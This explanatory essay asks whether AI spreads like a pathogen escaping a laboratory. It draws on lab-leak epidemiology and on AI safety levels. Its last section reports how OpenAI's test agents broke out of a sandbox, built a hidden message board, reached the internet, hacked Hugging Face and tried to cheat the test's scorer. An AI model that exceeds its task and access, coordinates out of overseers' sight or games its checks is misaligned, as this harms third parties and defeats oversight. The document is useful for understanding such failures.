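# Is the spread of capable AI models like a pathogen escaping from a laboratory?

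## What is being compared with what, and who makes the comparison?

People who worry about powerful AI often compare it to a dangerous pathogen in a laboratory. The AI company is the laboratory, the AI system is the pathogen, and everyone outside is the population it could infect. Some who make the comparison want AI companies to adopt biologists' safety habits. Others conclude that nobody will be able to contain a powerful AI once it gets out. The comparison came up often in the summer of 2026, after models OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into another company's servers.

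How good the comparison is depends on what exactly gets out, and with AI there is more than one candidate.

### Models, weights and capabilities

A model is the trained core of an AI system. Its developer feeds text and other data into a very large mathematical function and adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs are useful. The weights fit in a file, and anyone who has that file and enough computing power can run the model. Running the largest models takes many expensive, specialised chips.

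OpenAI and its rival Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on computers they control. Customers send requests and receive answers without holding the weights, so the company can refuse a request or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this control, because anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them, for example to remove restrictions the developer trained in. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released an open-weight model called Kimi K3 in July 2026. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), judged that it rivals the American "frontier" models, meaning the most capable models of the time.

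A capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, and quite different models can have the same capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that the company could not release it to the general public. According to Schneier, a Czech company called Aisle reproduced those results without Mythos's weights, using a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness, the software that passes instructions to a model and connects it to tools.

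### Three things that can get out

So "the AI got out" can describe any of these events:

- Someone outside the company obtains a copy of the weights, because a thief stole the file, an employee leaked it or the developer chose to publish it. That person can then run the model on machines the developer cannot switch off.
- Another developer rebuilds the capability, with a different model or a better harness. Nothing leaves the first company at all.
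- A running AI acts outside the environment its developer confined it to, typically a "sandbox", a walled-off set of computers for testing. This is a breakout. The weights may sit on the developer's own machines throughout, much as a hacker can rob a foreign bank without leaving the house.

Each event calls for a different kind of containment. Securing the file can stop a theft of weights, but it doesn't stop a competitor from building the same capability from scratch. Restricting chip sales may slow the competitor, but it won't fix a sandbox that a model can escape. A leaked file and a rebuilt capability both cause proliferation, meaning that more actors can use the capability, but a breakout by itself does not.

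No one has to make these distinctions with a pathogen, because the same organism escapes the laboratory, copies itself and does the harm. I suspect this is a large part of why people who think about AI in terms of germs switch from discussing one event to another without noticing.

### Who makes the comparison, and about what

Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, makes a careful version of the comparison in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025). AI companies use their own unreleased models for important work, including writing security code and analysing the results of safety tests, and Adler's reading of public documents suggested that they mostly do so without monitoring. In many industries that would endanger no outsiders. A carmaker, for example, can drive a defective prototype around its own campus without putting pedestrians in town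 at risk. Adler thought an AI company was closer to a biology laboratory, where a pathogen may leak if conditions such as air pressure aren't controlled. An AI that helps to write the code meant to contain it might exploit that role to escape. Adler's comparison concerns this kind of breakout, which he proposed to guard against by having companies log and analyse all internal use and later add systems that can intervene in real time.

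A reader objected that aircraft test flights are a better comparison. Engineers can test the parts of a plane indoors, but eventually they have to fly the whole plane, and then it can damage its surroundings. Adler replied that an internal test flight had not seemed to involve enough casualties, and that a flight with civilian passengers would already count as external deployment. Adler also meant the post to convey that a company might "irreparably breach containment". This last point matters most because an escaped pathogen can keep spreading, while a crashed plane does no further damage. Which comparison fits better therefore depends on whether an AI that breaks out can keep itself running and copy itself.

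The comparison reached a much wider audience after the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. One commentary was titled *OpenAI's Lab Leak* (2026), and *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), in The National Interest, described the agents as escaping "the lab where they were being tested". Both describe a breakout. The company statements quoted in *OpenAI's Lab Leak* mention stolen credentials and unknown software flaws, but not any copy of the weights leaving OpenAI.

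The personal blog post *AI: The Pathogen We Cannot Contain* (2026) makes the strongest form of the comparison. Its author asks readers to picture OpenAI as a biological warfare company and Hugging Face as the first human host of an escaped, possibly airborne virus "of the Ebola variety", and puts AI models in the same class as Ebola. Yet the post also reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and it gives no sign that Hugging Face passed anything on, as a first patient would have to do to start an epidemic.

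Other writers use the comparison to make a point about regulation. *What went wrong*, a CNN report (Gold, 2026), opens by contrasting the strict regulation of experiments on dangerous viruses with the absence of such rules for AI agents. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, a satire by the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026), draws the same contrast. It retells the year's AI incidents as viruses leaking from "Lab 1" and "Lab 2", while an imaginary bystander asks with growing alarm whether anyone is going to regulate these people. Both arguments hold if careless work in either field can hurt outsiders, even if AI is not contagious.

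In the *Washington Examiner* article *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, compared the development of AI to gain-of-function research, experiments that can make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. The two subjects were in the news together. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) listed a formal US ban on "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the same week as Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had hacked three companies during safety tests. Borelli's worry is about creating the dangerous thing, but Borelli also refers to the companies "behind AI proliferation" and says that AI has already had its own "lab leaks", meaning breakouts. The proposed remedy also departs from the analogy. Borelli welcomes the ban on funding gain-of-function research but rejects that "extreme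 approach" for AI, and asks instead for compulsory incident reports, more government visibility into what companies use internally, and a way to pace development.

Schneier's essay uses the image of a genie rather than a pathogen, but it shows most clearly how an argument can slide from one model's escape to the spread of capable models in general. It begins with the breakout at OpenAI. Schneier then argues that nothing about the incident was exclusive to OpenAI's models, because smaller models in better harnesses can match frontier models, as Aisle's did, and because anyone can download Kimi K3. He concludes that all attempts at control are futile, including export controls on chips, kill switches and a pause in research. This argument barely depends on the breakout. If OpenAI's sandbox had held, Kimi K3 would still have been free to download and Aisle would still have had its results. Schneier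 may be right about export controls, but the evidence for that is how quickly rivals catch up, not the failure of a sandbox.

Whether AI spreads like a pathogen is a separate question from whether it could help people design new pandemic viruses. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, starts from the similarity between fears about AI and fears about gain-of-function research, but deals mostly with the second question. That danger could be real even if AI did not spread like a virus.

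### How the choice of comparison shapes policy

In *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including "black box", "stochastic parrot", nuclear weapons and the new electricity. The list doesn't include pathogens or laboratory leaks. "Toxin", which refers to AI's effect on the information people read, is about the closest entry. Maas traces how such analogies influence what inventors build, what scholars study, which problems reach regulators, how policymakers frame those problems, and how legislatures and courts respond.

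One of Maas's cases is directly relevant to the release of AI models. People who saw AI as an open science wanted researchers to share new findings whatever the risk. Others compared AI to computer security, where publishing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders because they can patch it. Maas warns that both comparisons may mislead. Some AI capabilities exploit weaknesses in society, which can be far harder to fix than software, if they can be fixed at all.

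The size of the effect is easy to exaggerate. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which researchers described crime to some participants as a "beast" and to others as a "virus". The virus group was more likely to recommend measures like those used in public health. But a majority of that group still preferred law-and-order responses, although a smaller one than in the beast group.

Something similar may have happened after July 2026, when commentators attached different remedies to different images. A statement from the Office of Rep. Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), put both image and remedy in its headline. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reported a call for "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before releases. Schneier, who described the genie as already out of the bottle,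 wanted the US government to promise not to ban models with strong cyber capabilities, so that defenders could use them. These cases are weaker evidence than the experiment, since a politician who already wants a kill switch will naturally choose the image of a cage.

### When an analogy supports a conclusion

*Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the differences between the two are more compelling than the similarities. Germs attack human bodies, which change little and which medicine understands increasingly well, whereas AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, politics and the economy. Biology also has reporting standards, known bodies that receive the reports, and protocols for handling dangerous agents, and the post reports no equivalents for AI. Some of this is out of date, because the European Union's powers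 to enforce its AI Act took effect in August 2026, according to *Five Things*. Nor does every difference weaken the comparison. Gold and Rasmussen base their whole complaint on the gap in regulation, so this difference supports their argument. The post accepts that the comparison can still be a useful analytic tool if people keep its limits in mind.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. That a model is not alive is therefore a weak objection to comparing it with a pathogen.

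It is harder to decide which similarities count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of the argument: two cases are alike in certain known respects, the first has some further feature, so the second probably or plausibly has it too. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. Subtracting the number of differences from the number of similarities does not work, because many of both are irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required the shared features to be causally connected to the further feature in the first case. Paul Bartha later loosened this into two conditions. There must be a clear connection in the first case, not necessarily causal, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from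 holding in the second.

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. All of that is true of Mars. But Reid's list does not show that these features make the Earth habitable, so adding more features of the same sort would hardly help. Reid was modest enough to claim only that the idea was "not unreasonable". An analogy can be strong enough to justify investigating a claim but far too weak to establish it. The comparison between AI models and germs would therefore have to be much stronger to support "containment is hopeless" than to support "AI companies should take a look at how virologists handle accidents".

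For each inference, then, the test is this: does the feature that makes it true of pathogens hold for AI?

When a pathogen that has escaped cannot be recalled, the reason is that infected people infect others without anyone deciding that they should. A file of weights spreads because people copy it, so if nobody can recall it, the reason is what those people do with their copies. When someone rebuilds a capability, there is no escaped object to recall. A running AI that breaks out shares the pathogen's feature only if it can get hold of computers and install itself on them without help. Where that feature is missing, the conclusion that nobody can recall the AI may still be true, but it needs evidence about AI to support it. The biological half of the comparison also needs checking, because it often assumes that a germ that leaves a laboratory will spread.

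## What happens when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory?

Dangerous germs have escaped from laboratories many times. Some escapes infected nobody, and one may have started a flu pandemic. The outcome depended much more on the germ and how people responded than on the escape.

### How often it happens

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to cases in the community and 29 led to deaths. The abstract says all 70 caused outbreaks among the wider public, which doesn't fit the figure of 56. The paper also uses "leak" broadly. One of the seven cases it examines closely is the Cutter incident of 1955, when a Californian company sold polio vaccine that still contained live virus. The virus left the premises in a product that the company meant people to receive.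 It left 164 people severely paralysed and killed 10.

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) counts infections and escapes separately. It lists 309 people, from 94 reports, who caught an infection while working or studying in a laboratory. Eight of them died. Half of the 309 had *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, including 109 students and laboratory employees infected in a single American outbreak. The paper lists only 16 pathogen escapes, and in four of those the pathogen never got past the laboratory's outer barrier.

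The review lists human infections for five of the 16 escapes. Two of them infected only a laboratory worker. The other three caused an outbreak of SARS in Beijing, a few polio cases in India, and 10,528 human infections with *Brucella* bacteria that leaked from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China.

Five in 16 is much lower than 56 in 70, mostly because the two lists include different kinds of incident. Blacksell and colleagues include near misses, such as the old smallpox vials that turned up in a cold store near Washington in 2014 and infected nobody. A list that goes back to 1901 will mostly contain escapes that somebody noticed because people fell ill. US reports to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) are a better guide to how often a breach leads to illness. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues,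 2013) cites 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved an infected worker, and none of those workers died or infected anyone else.

All these totals are probably too low. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, note that there is no mandatory reporting system. The totals also depend on how hard reviewers look. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than double the earlier figure, for a period only three years longer. Most of the missing escapes were probably harmless, since an epidemic is harder to overlook than a needle-stick. But outbreaks can be missing too, because one that begins in a laboratory is recorded as natural if nobody realises where it started.

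### Four escapes and how they ended

In May 1977, an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in northeast China, then spread to the Soviet Union and the rest of the world. H1N1 flu had vanished from humans in 1957. Flu viruses mutate constantly, yet the 1977 virus was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, so it had very probably been stored in a freezer for the intervening decades. It was mild and mainly affected people aged 26 and under, who had no immunity to it. It spread quickly among them, and at the US Air Force Academy 3,280 cadets, 76% of the total, fell ill within nine days.

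Nobody has documented the release, so researchers infer its origin from the virus's genes. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, consider a laboratory accident, a failed vaccine trial and a deliberate release, and think the vaccine trial is the most likely. Chinese and Soviet scientists had been testing live flu vaccines. Many of the 1977 samples could not multiply at higher temperatures, a typical result of weakening a virus for a vaccine. Nearly identical viruses also appeared in three places in China at almost the same time, which a single accident would not easily explain. Burke and Schleunes (2024), in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic*, also connect the virus to vaccine work, which they trace to an American swine flu scare in 1976. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* treats both an accident and a vaccine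 trial as possible, while Dhawan and colleagues treat an accidental release as settled.

When a laboratory worker catches flu, the chain of infection starts with one person and often dies out by chance. A vaccine trial could have started the 1977 flu epidemic with many chains at once. Rozo and Gronvall report one Chinese virologist's private account that researchers had exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1 virus. If the epidemic began that way, there was probably no known case, at least up to 2015, of a laboratory accident causing a global epidemic. It is still uncertain whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. The World Health Organization's advisory group considers spread from animals the best-supported explanation, but it could not rule out an accident because it did not receive all the information it had asked for.

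The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, killed dozens of people without starting a wider epidemic. In April 1979 someone at a military anthrax plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machinery ran for several hours and blew spores over the area. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, a paper that uses the release to test a warning system, gives 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths. The true figures are unknown, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

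Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the plant. Livestock had died farther out along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would not explain this pattern. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the accident thirteen years after it happened.

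Anthrax does not normally pass between people. Each victim had to inhale spores from the plant, so the outbreak could not spread beyond the people exposed to the original cloud. Inhaled spores can lie dormant for weeks, which is how some victims could fall ill about six weeks after the release without catching the disease from someone else.

SARS spreads from person to person. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the epidemic contained on 5 July 2003 (Taylor, Wentworth and colleagues, 2005, *SARS Coronaviruses and Highly Pathogenic Influenza Viruses*). Within a year the virus had escaped from laboratories in three places. In Singapore a student caught it from West Nile virus samples contaminated with SARS. Investigators identified 84 contacts and quarantined 25 of them at home. In Taiwan a military researcher in a laboratory at biosafety level 4, the strictest grade, rushed to clean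 up a leaking waste bag without proper protection before flying to a conference. Neither infected anyone else, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*.

SARS spread further after the 2004 escape in Beijing. A graduate student at the National Institute of Virology, who did not work with the SARS virus, fell ill in March and travelled home by train. Her mother looked after her, caught the disease and died. A nurse who had treated the student also caught it and infected five more people. Three other people at the institute caught SARS independently, bringing the total to eleven. The authorities quarantined at least 747 people. *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* (CIDRAP News, 2004) reported that by 18 May, more than three weeks after the last patient went into isolation, WHO had concluded that transmission had probably ended. According to a later notice on the CDC's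 *SARS Update* (2004) page, there have been no known cases anywhere since 2004.

The Beijing outbreak is better evidence that control measures work than the Singapore and Taiwan cases, where the virus might not have spread further even without them. In Beijing, the student infected two people and the nurse infected five, so the outbreak was growing before isolation and quarantine took effect. The season may also have helped contain it, since Dhawan and colleagues note that SARS spreads less in summer.

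The 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease near Pirbright, in southern England, also spread before it ended. The disease mainly affects cattle, sheep and pigs. In July the virus leaked from a damaged drain between a vaccine plant and a research institute on the same site, and mud carried it to nearby farms, partly on the tyres of construction vehicles. The laboratory origin is an inference, but a strong one, because the strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated anywhere, while the vaccine plant grew it in large quantities and the institute held small amounts. Each organisation blamed the other, and it is still uncertain which of them the virus came from.

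Officials declared this outbreak over and relaxed the restrictions, but they had missed an infected farm, and a second cluster appeared in September. In all, the virus infected 278 animals on eight premises, and the authorities had 1,578 animals killed. Dhawan and colleagues put the outbreak's R0, the average number of new infections that each infection causes before any control, at about 15, compared with about 4 for Britain's much larger epidemic of 2001. The outbreak was stopped despite its high R0, partly because the hosts were farm animals. A government can forbid farmers to move their cattle and order herds killed, but it can't control people this way.

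### Why some outbreaks can be stopped

The Sverdlovsk outbreak ended because anthrax does not spread from person to person. It is harder to explain why SARS stopped at eleven cases in Beijing while flu spread worldwide in 1977. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) found that whether an outbreak can be controlled depends as much on when transmission occurs as on how much occurs.

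R0 is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. Once people start to isolate the sick or trace their contacts, this average falls, and the new value is called R. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1, because each round of infections is then smaller than the one before.

R0 does not determine how quickly an outbreak grows. That also depends on the generation time, Tg, the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Early in an outbreak, the number of cases doubles in roughly this time:

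doubling time ≈ ln(2) × Tg / (R0 − 1), where ln(2) is about 0.69

If a flu has a generation time of three days and an R0 of 1.5, cases double about every four days. Health officials who need two weeks to react will then face about ten times as many cases as when they began. With a generation time of three weeks, cases would rise by only about 40% in the same two weeks.

Fraser and colleagues added a quantity, θ (theta), for the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop them. It matters because doctors usually decide whom to isolate by looking for symptoms.

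Suppose R0 is 4 and θ is 25%. On average, each infected person infects one other before showing symptoms and three afterwards. If every patient goes into isolation at the first symptom, those three infections never happen, and one remains. If only 80% of patients do, isolation prevents 2.4 infections and leaves 1.6, so the outbreak keeps growing. In general, the visible part of transmission is R0 × (1 − θ), and isolating a share ε (epsilon) of patients removes that share of it:

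R = R0 − ε × R0 × (1 − θ) = R0 × [1 − ε(1 − θ)]

If isolation is perfect, ε equals 1 and the formula reduces to R = R0 × θ, so R is below 1 only if θ is below 1/R0. Even perfect isolation therefore fails if the average patient infects one or more people before showing symptoms.

The table applies the formula to three diseases. The ranges come from Fraser and colleagues, except the lower range for influenza, which Merler and colleagues give for past pandemics.

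| Disease | R0 | θ | R with perfect isolation | R with 90% of patients isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | below 11% | below 0.44 | below 0.8 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 2 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| Influenza, past pandemics | 1.3 to 2 | 30 to 50% | 0.4 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Influenza, highest possible R0 | 21 | 30 to 50% | 6.3 to 10.5 | 7.8 to 11.6 |

Isolating patients can control SARS because they shed the most virus five to ten days after they fall ill, which leaves time to act. Even with an R0 of 4, isolating about 85% of patients at the first symptom would be enough to stop an outbreak. Some estimates put R0 as high as 7, but even then perfect isolation would bring R down to 0.77, low enough for the outbreak to die out.

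Isolation alone would control smallpox if R0 is 4, because θ is below the required 25%, but it might not if R0 is 10, because θ may not be below the required 10%. Fraser and colleagues therefore also simulated contact tracing, in which health workers find the people a patient has already infected and quarantine them before they pass the disease on. In the simulations, isolation and effective tracing together controlled smallpox even at the highest plausible R0.

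Whether isolation could control influenza depends on its R0, which is uncertain. Fraser and colleagues could set only an upper limit of 21, which they took from a 1978 outbreak of H1N1 at a boys' boarding school. Isolation would fail at that level, but at the values typical of past pandemics, perfect isolation would bring R down to 1 or less, so in theory flu looks nearly as manageable as SARS.

In practice, isolation is neither perfect nor immediate. Someone who starts to feel feverish at work may stay until the end of the day, which is a substantial delay when the generation time is about three days. Fraser and colleagues count transmission during such delays as part of θ, since isolation comes too late to prevent it. If delays raised θ from 50% to 70%, a flu with an R0 of 2 would have an R of 1.4 even if every patient eventually went into isolation. Flu can therefore be harder to stop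 than SARS, even though each flu patient infects fewer people.

A disease that spreads slowly, such as HIV, can still be hard to control. People can carry the virus for years before they develop AIDS, and Fraser and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of transmission happens before symptoms appear. Even at 80%, perfect isolation of everyone with symptoms would control the disease only if R0 were below 1.25.

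These formulas describe averages, but a real escape may begin with one person. Merler and colleagues simulated a case in which a worker at a laboratory in the Netherlands catches a new strain of flu and nobody knows yet. With no response, the virus died out in about three-quarters of the simulations when R0 was 1.1, but in fewer than a fifth when R0 was above 2.

The researchers then added quarantine, contact tracing and school closures to the model. Containment succeeded more than 90% of the time, but only if R0 was 1.5 or less. The contained outbreaks had a median of three infections. Failures at these low values of R0 came mostly from escapes that nobody detected, for example because the worker infected a stranger while no one at the laboratory or at home seemed ill. For strains with an R0 above 1.5, between 5% and 15% of escapes could go unnoticed, depending on how many infections health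 workers could recognise. These figures may be optimistic, because the model assumes good surveillance around the laboratory and a government willing to close 90% of schools within 30 kilometres.

### What "under control" means

Whether an outbreak was controllable also depends on what people wanted to achieve. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, give three example definitions:

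- Local elimination means that transmission stops altogether within a defined area. Health authorities have aimed for this in outbreaks of Ebola in sub-Saharan Africa.
- Preventing epidemic growth means keeping R below 1. The British government chose this goal for mpox in 2022 and 2023, because it judged local elimination impossible in the time available.
- Manageable impact means keeping the number of severe cases below a chosen limit. Many governments imposed lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic to stop hospitals from being overwhelmed.

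If R stays below 1 for long enough, the disease is eliminated. A government that aims only for manageable impact may accept that the disease will circulate indefinitely.

SARS and COVID-19 are both coronavirus diseases, and they ended up at opposite ends of this scale. SARS killed around 800 people before health authorities eliminated it. COVID-19 killed millions, and its virus still circulates. According to Thompson and colleagues, a key reason is that people without symptoms cause a substantial share of COVID-19 infections. For SARS, detailed studies of clusters had not confirmed a single case of such transmission by 2004. The formula shows how much difference this can make. With an R0 of 3 and a θ of 11%, perfect isolation brings R down to 0.33. If θ were 40% instead, R would be 1.2 and the outbreak would keep growing. (The 40% is an illustration, not an estimate for COVID-19.)

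Besides spreading undetected, an outbreak can grow too fast for contact tracing, which works while there are few cases. The COVID-19 virus also evolved. The Alpha variant caused a surge in Britain, and Omicron could evade much of the immunity that people had from vaccines or earlier infections. Countries also had different resources, so an outbreak that a rich country could control might continue in a poorer one and then spread back.

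Whether COVID-19 could be controlled, however, depends on the goal. Global elimination failed, but Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and China all pursued local elimination during the pandemic. Mass testing let health workers find infected people who had no symptoms, which partly made up for the high θ. Thompson and colleagues think the disease might now count as under control, in the sense that its impact is manageable, in populations where vaccination has made severe illness much less likely.

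None of the formulas above includes where the first patient caught the disease. A laboratory origin can still affect how an outbreak starts. Investigators may know exactly where to look, as they did in Singapore, or officials may hide the accident, as they did in Sverdlovsk. But when the SARS virus escaped in Beijing, doctors still had time to isolate patients before their most infectious period, and isolation and quarantine worked again. Escape does not by itself make a pathogen uncontrollable. Judging whether the same is true of AI requires knowing whether it reproduces by itself, how visible its spread is, how fast it spreads compared with the response, and what hosts it depends on.

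## How well do AI companies keep their models contained?

Laboratories that handle dangerous germs follow containment rules that get stricter with the risk. Anthropic wrote similar rules for AI models in 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted such frameworks. But the best evidence of how well containment works in practice comes from July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and OpenAI took eleven days to notice.

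### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

American biosafety rules have four levels.

| Level | Typical organisms | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* | An ordinary bench, handwashing, no food or drink |
| 2 | Germs that cause disease but that doctors can usually treat, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, gloves, ventilated cabinets for work that makes splashes or sprays |
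| 3 | Germs that can kill people who breathe them in, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Air that flows inwards, two sets of doors, cabinets for all work with the germ |
| 4 | Often fatal germs with few or no treatments, such as Ebola | Suits with their own air supply or sealed cabinets, an isolated zone, filtered exhaust air |

Laboratory staff choose a biosafety level based on the organism and what they plan to do with it. Growing a germ in bulk can require a higher level than testing a swab for it. This works because somebody has usually identified the organism beforehand, but it fails when staff are wrong about what a sample contains, as in Singapore, where a student's West Nile virus samples also contained SARS.

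Anthropic described its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, as "modeled loosely after" the biological ones. Under the original scheme, stricter protection becomes compulsory when a model reaches a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The protections cover both misuse of the model and theft of its weights:

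- ASL-2 is the baseline. Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defends the weights against opportunistic thieves.
- ASL-3 has to withstand sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. It includes classifiers, which are separate AI filters that block dangerous exchanges, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them.

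Developers have to test a new model to find out what it can do, and tests can miss things. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques that can bring out more of a model's ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In May 2025 the company applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. As Anthropic explained in *Activating ASL-3 protections*, its policy required the higher level unless testing had shown that a model was far enough below the threshold. Laboratories treat unidentified samples with similar caution.

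As models have improved, it has become harder to tell whether they have reached capability thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out that it had with confidence was increasingly difficult, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic has since reduced the role of the levels. In the version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, they describe only the protections that existing models already have. Models that could help with chemical or biological weapons keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For more capable future models, Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. It no longer lists the controls it will require, because it found such lists too rigid.

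Anthropic has also withdrawn its promise to maintain adequate safeguards whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace. GovAI thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. The change is still a clear departure from biosafety, where a laboratory can't study Ebola in an ordinary room just because a competitor does.

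ASL-2 and ASL-3 mainly address the risk that people will misuse or steal a model, but the problem in July 2026 was the model's own behaviour.

### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

The incident began with ExploitGym, a test for AI agents, which are models in a harness that lets them run commands and work by themselves. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to exploit the flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block hacking requests from customers. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but it could install software from a shared internal server that was connected to the internet.

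The problems had started in May, during training. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 12 May an agent left a note on the shared server asking other agents to upload a file it needed. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this around the same time.

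On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server and crashed it. Investigators then discovered that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew about, which also wiped the message board. The leaders of the response did not realise how significant the board was, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

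By the next day the agents had used a previously unknown flaw to get back on the internet and had set up a new message board. A research model did most of the hacking. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part.

The test's difficulty contributed to the incident. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat, and guessed that Hugging Face might host useful material about the test.

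On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials openly available online and shared them on the board. On 11 July agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of one system to having administrator access across several. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

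Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but the company did not yet know whose it was. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, because agents were by then breaking into its research systems, and OpenAI began to stop the tests. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its first public announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the activity on OpenAI's systems, but Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its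 own servers six days before.

### What METR found

OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' records at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part because they expected the results to help the group.

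METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI and Hugging Face had first said that the agents wanted to steal the answers. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They had also read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not help the agents.

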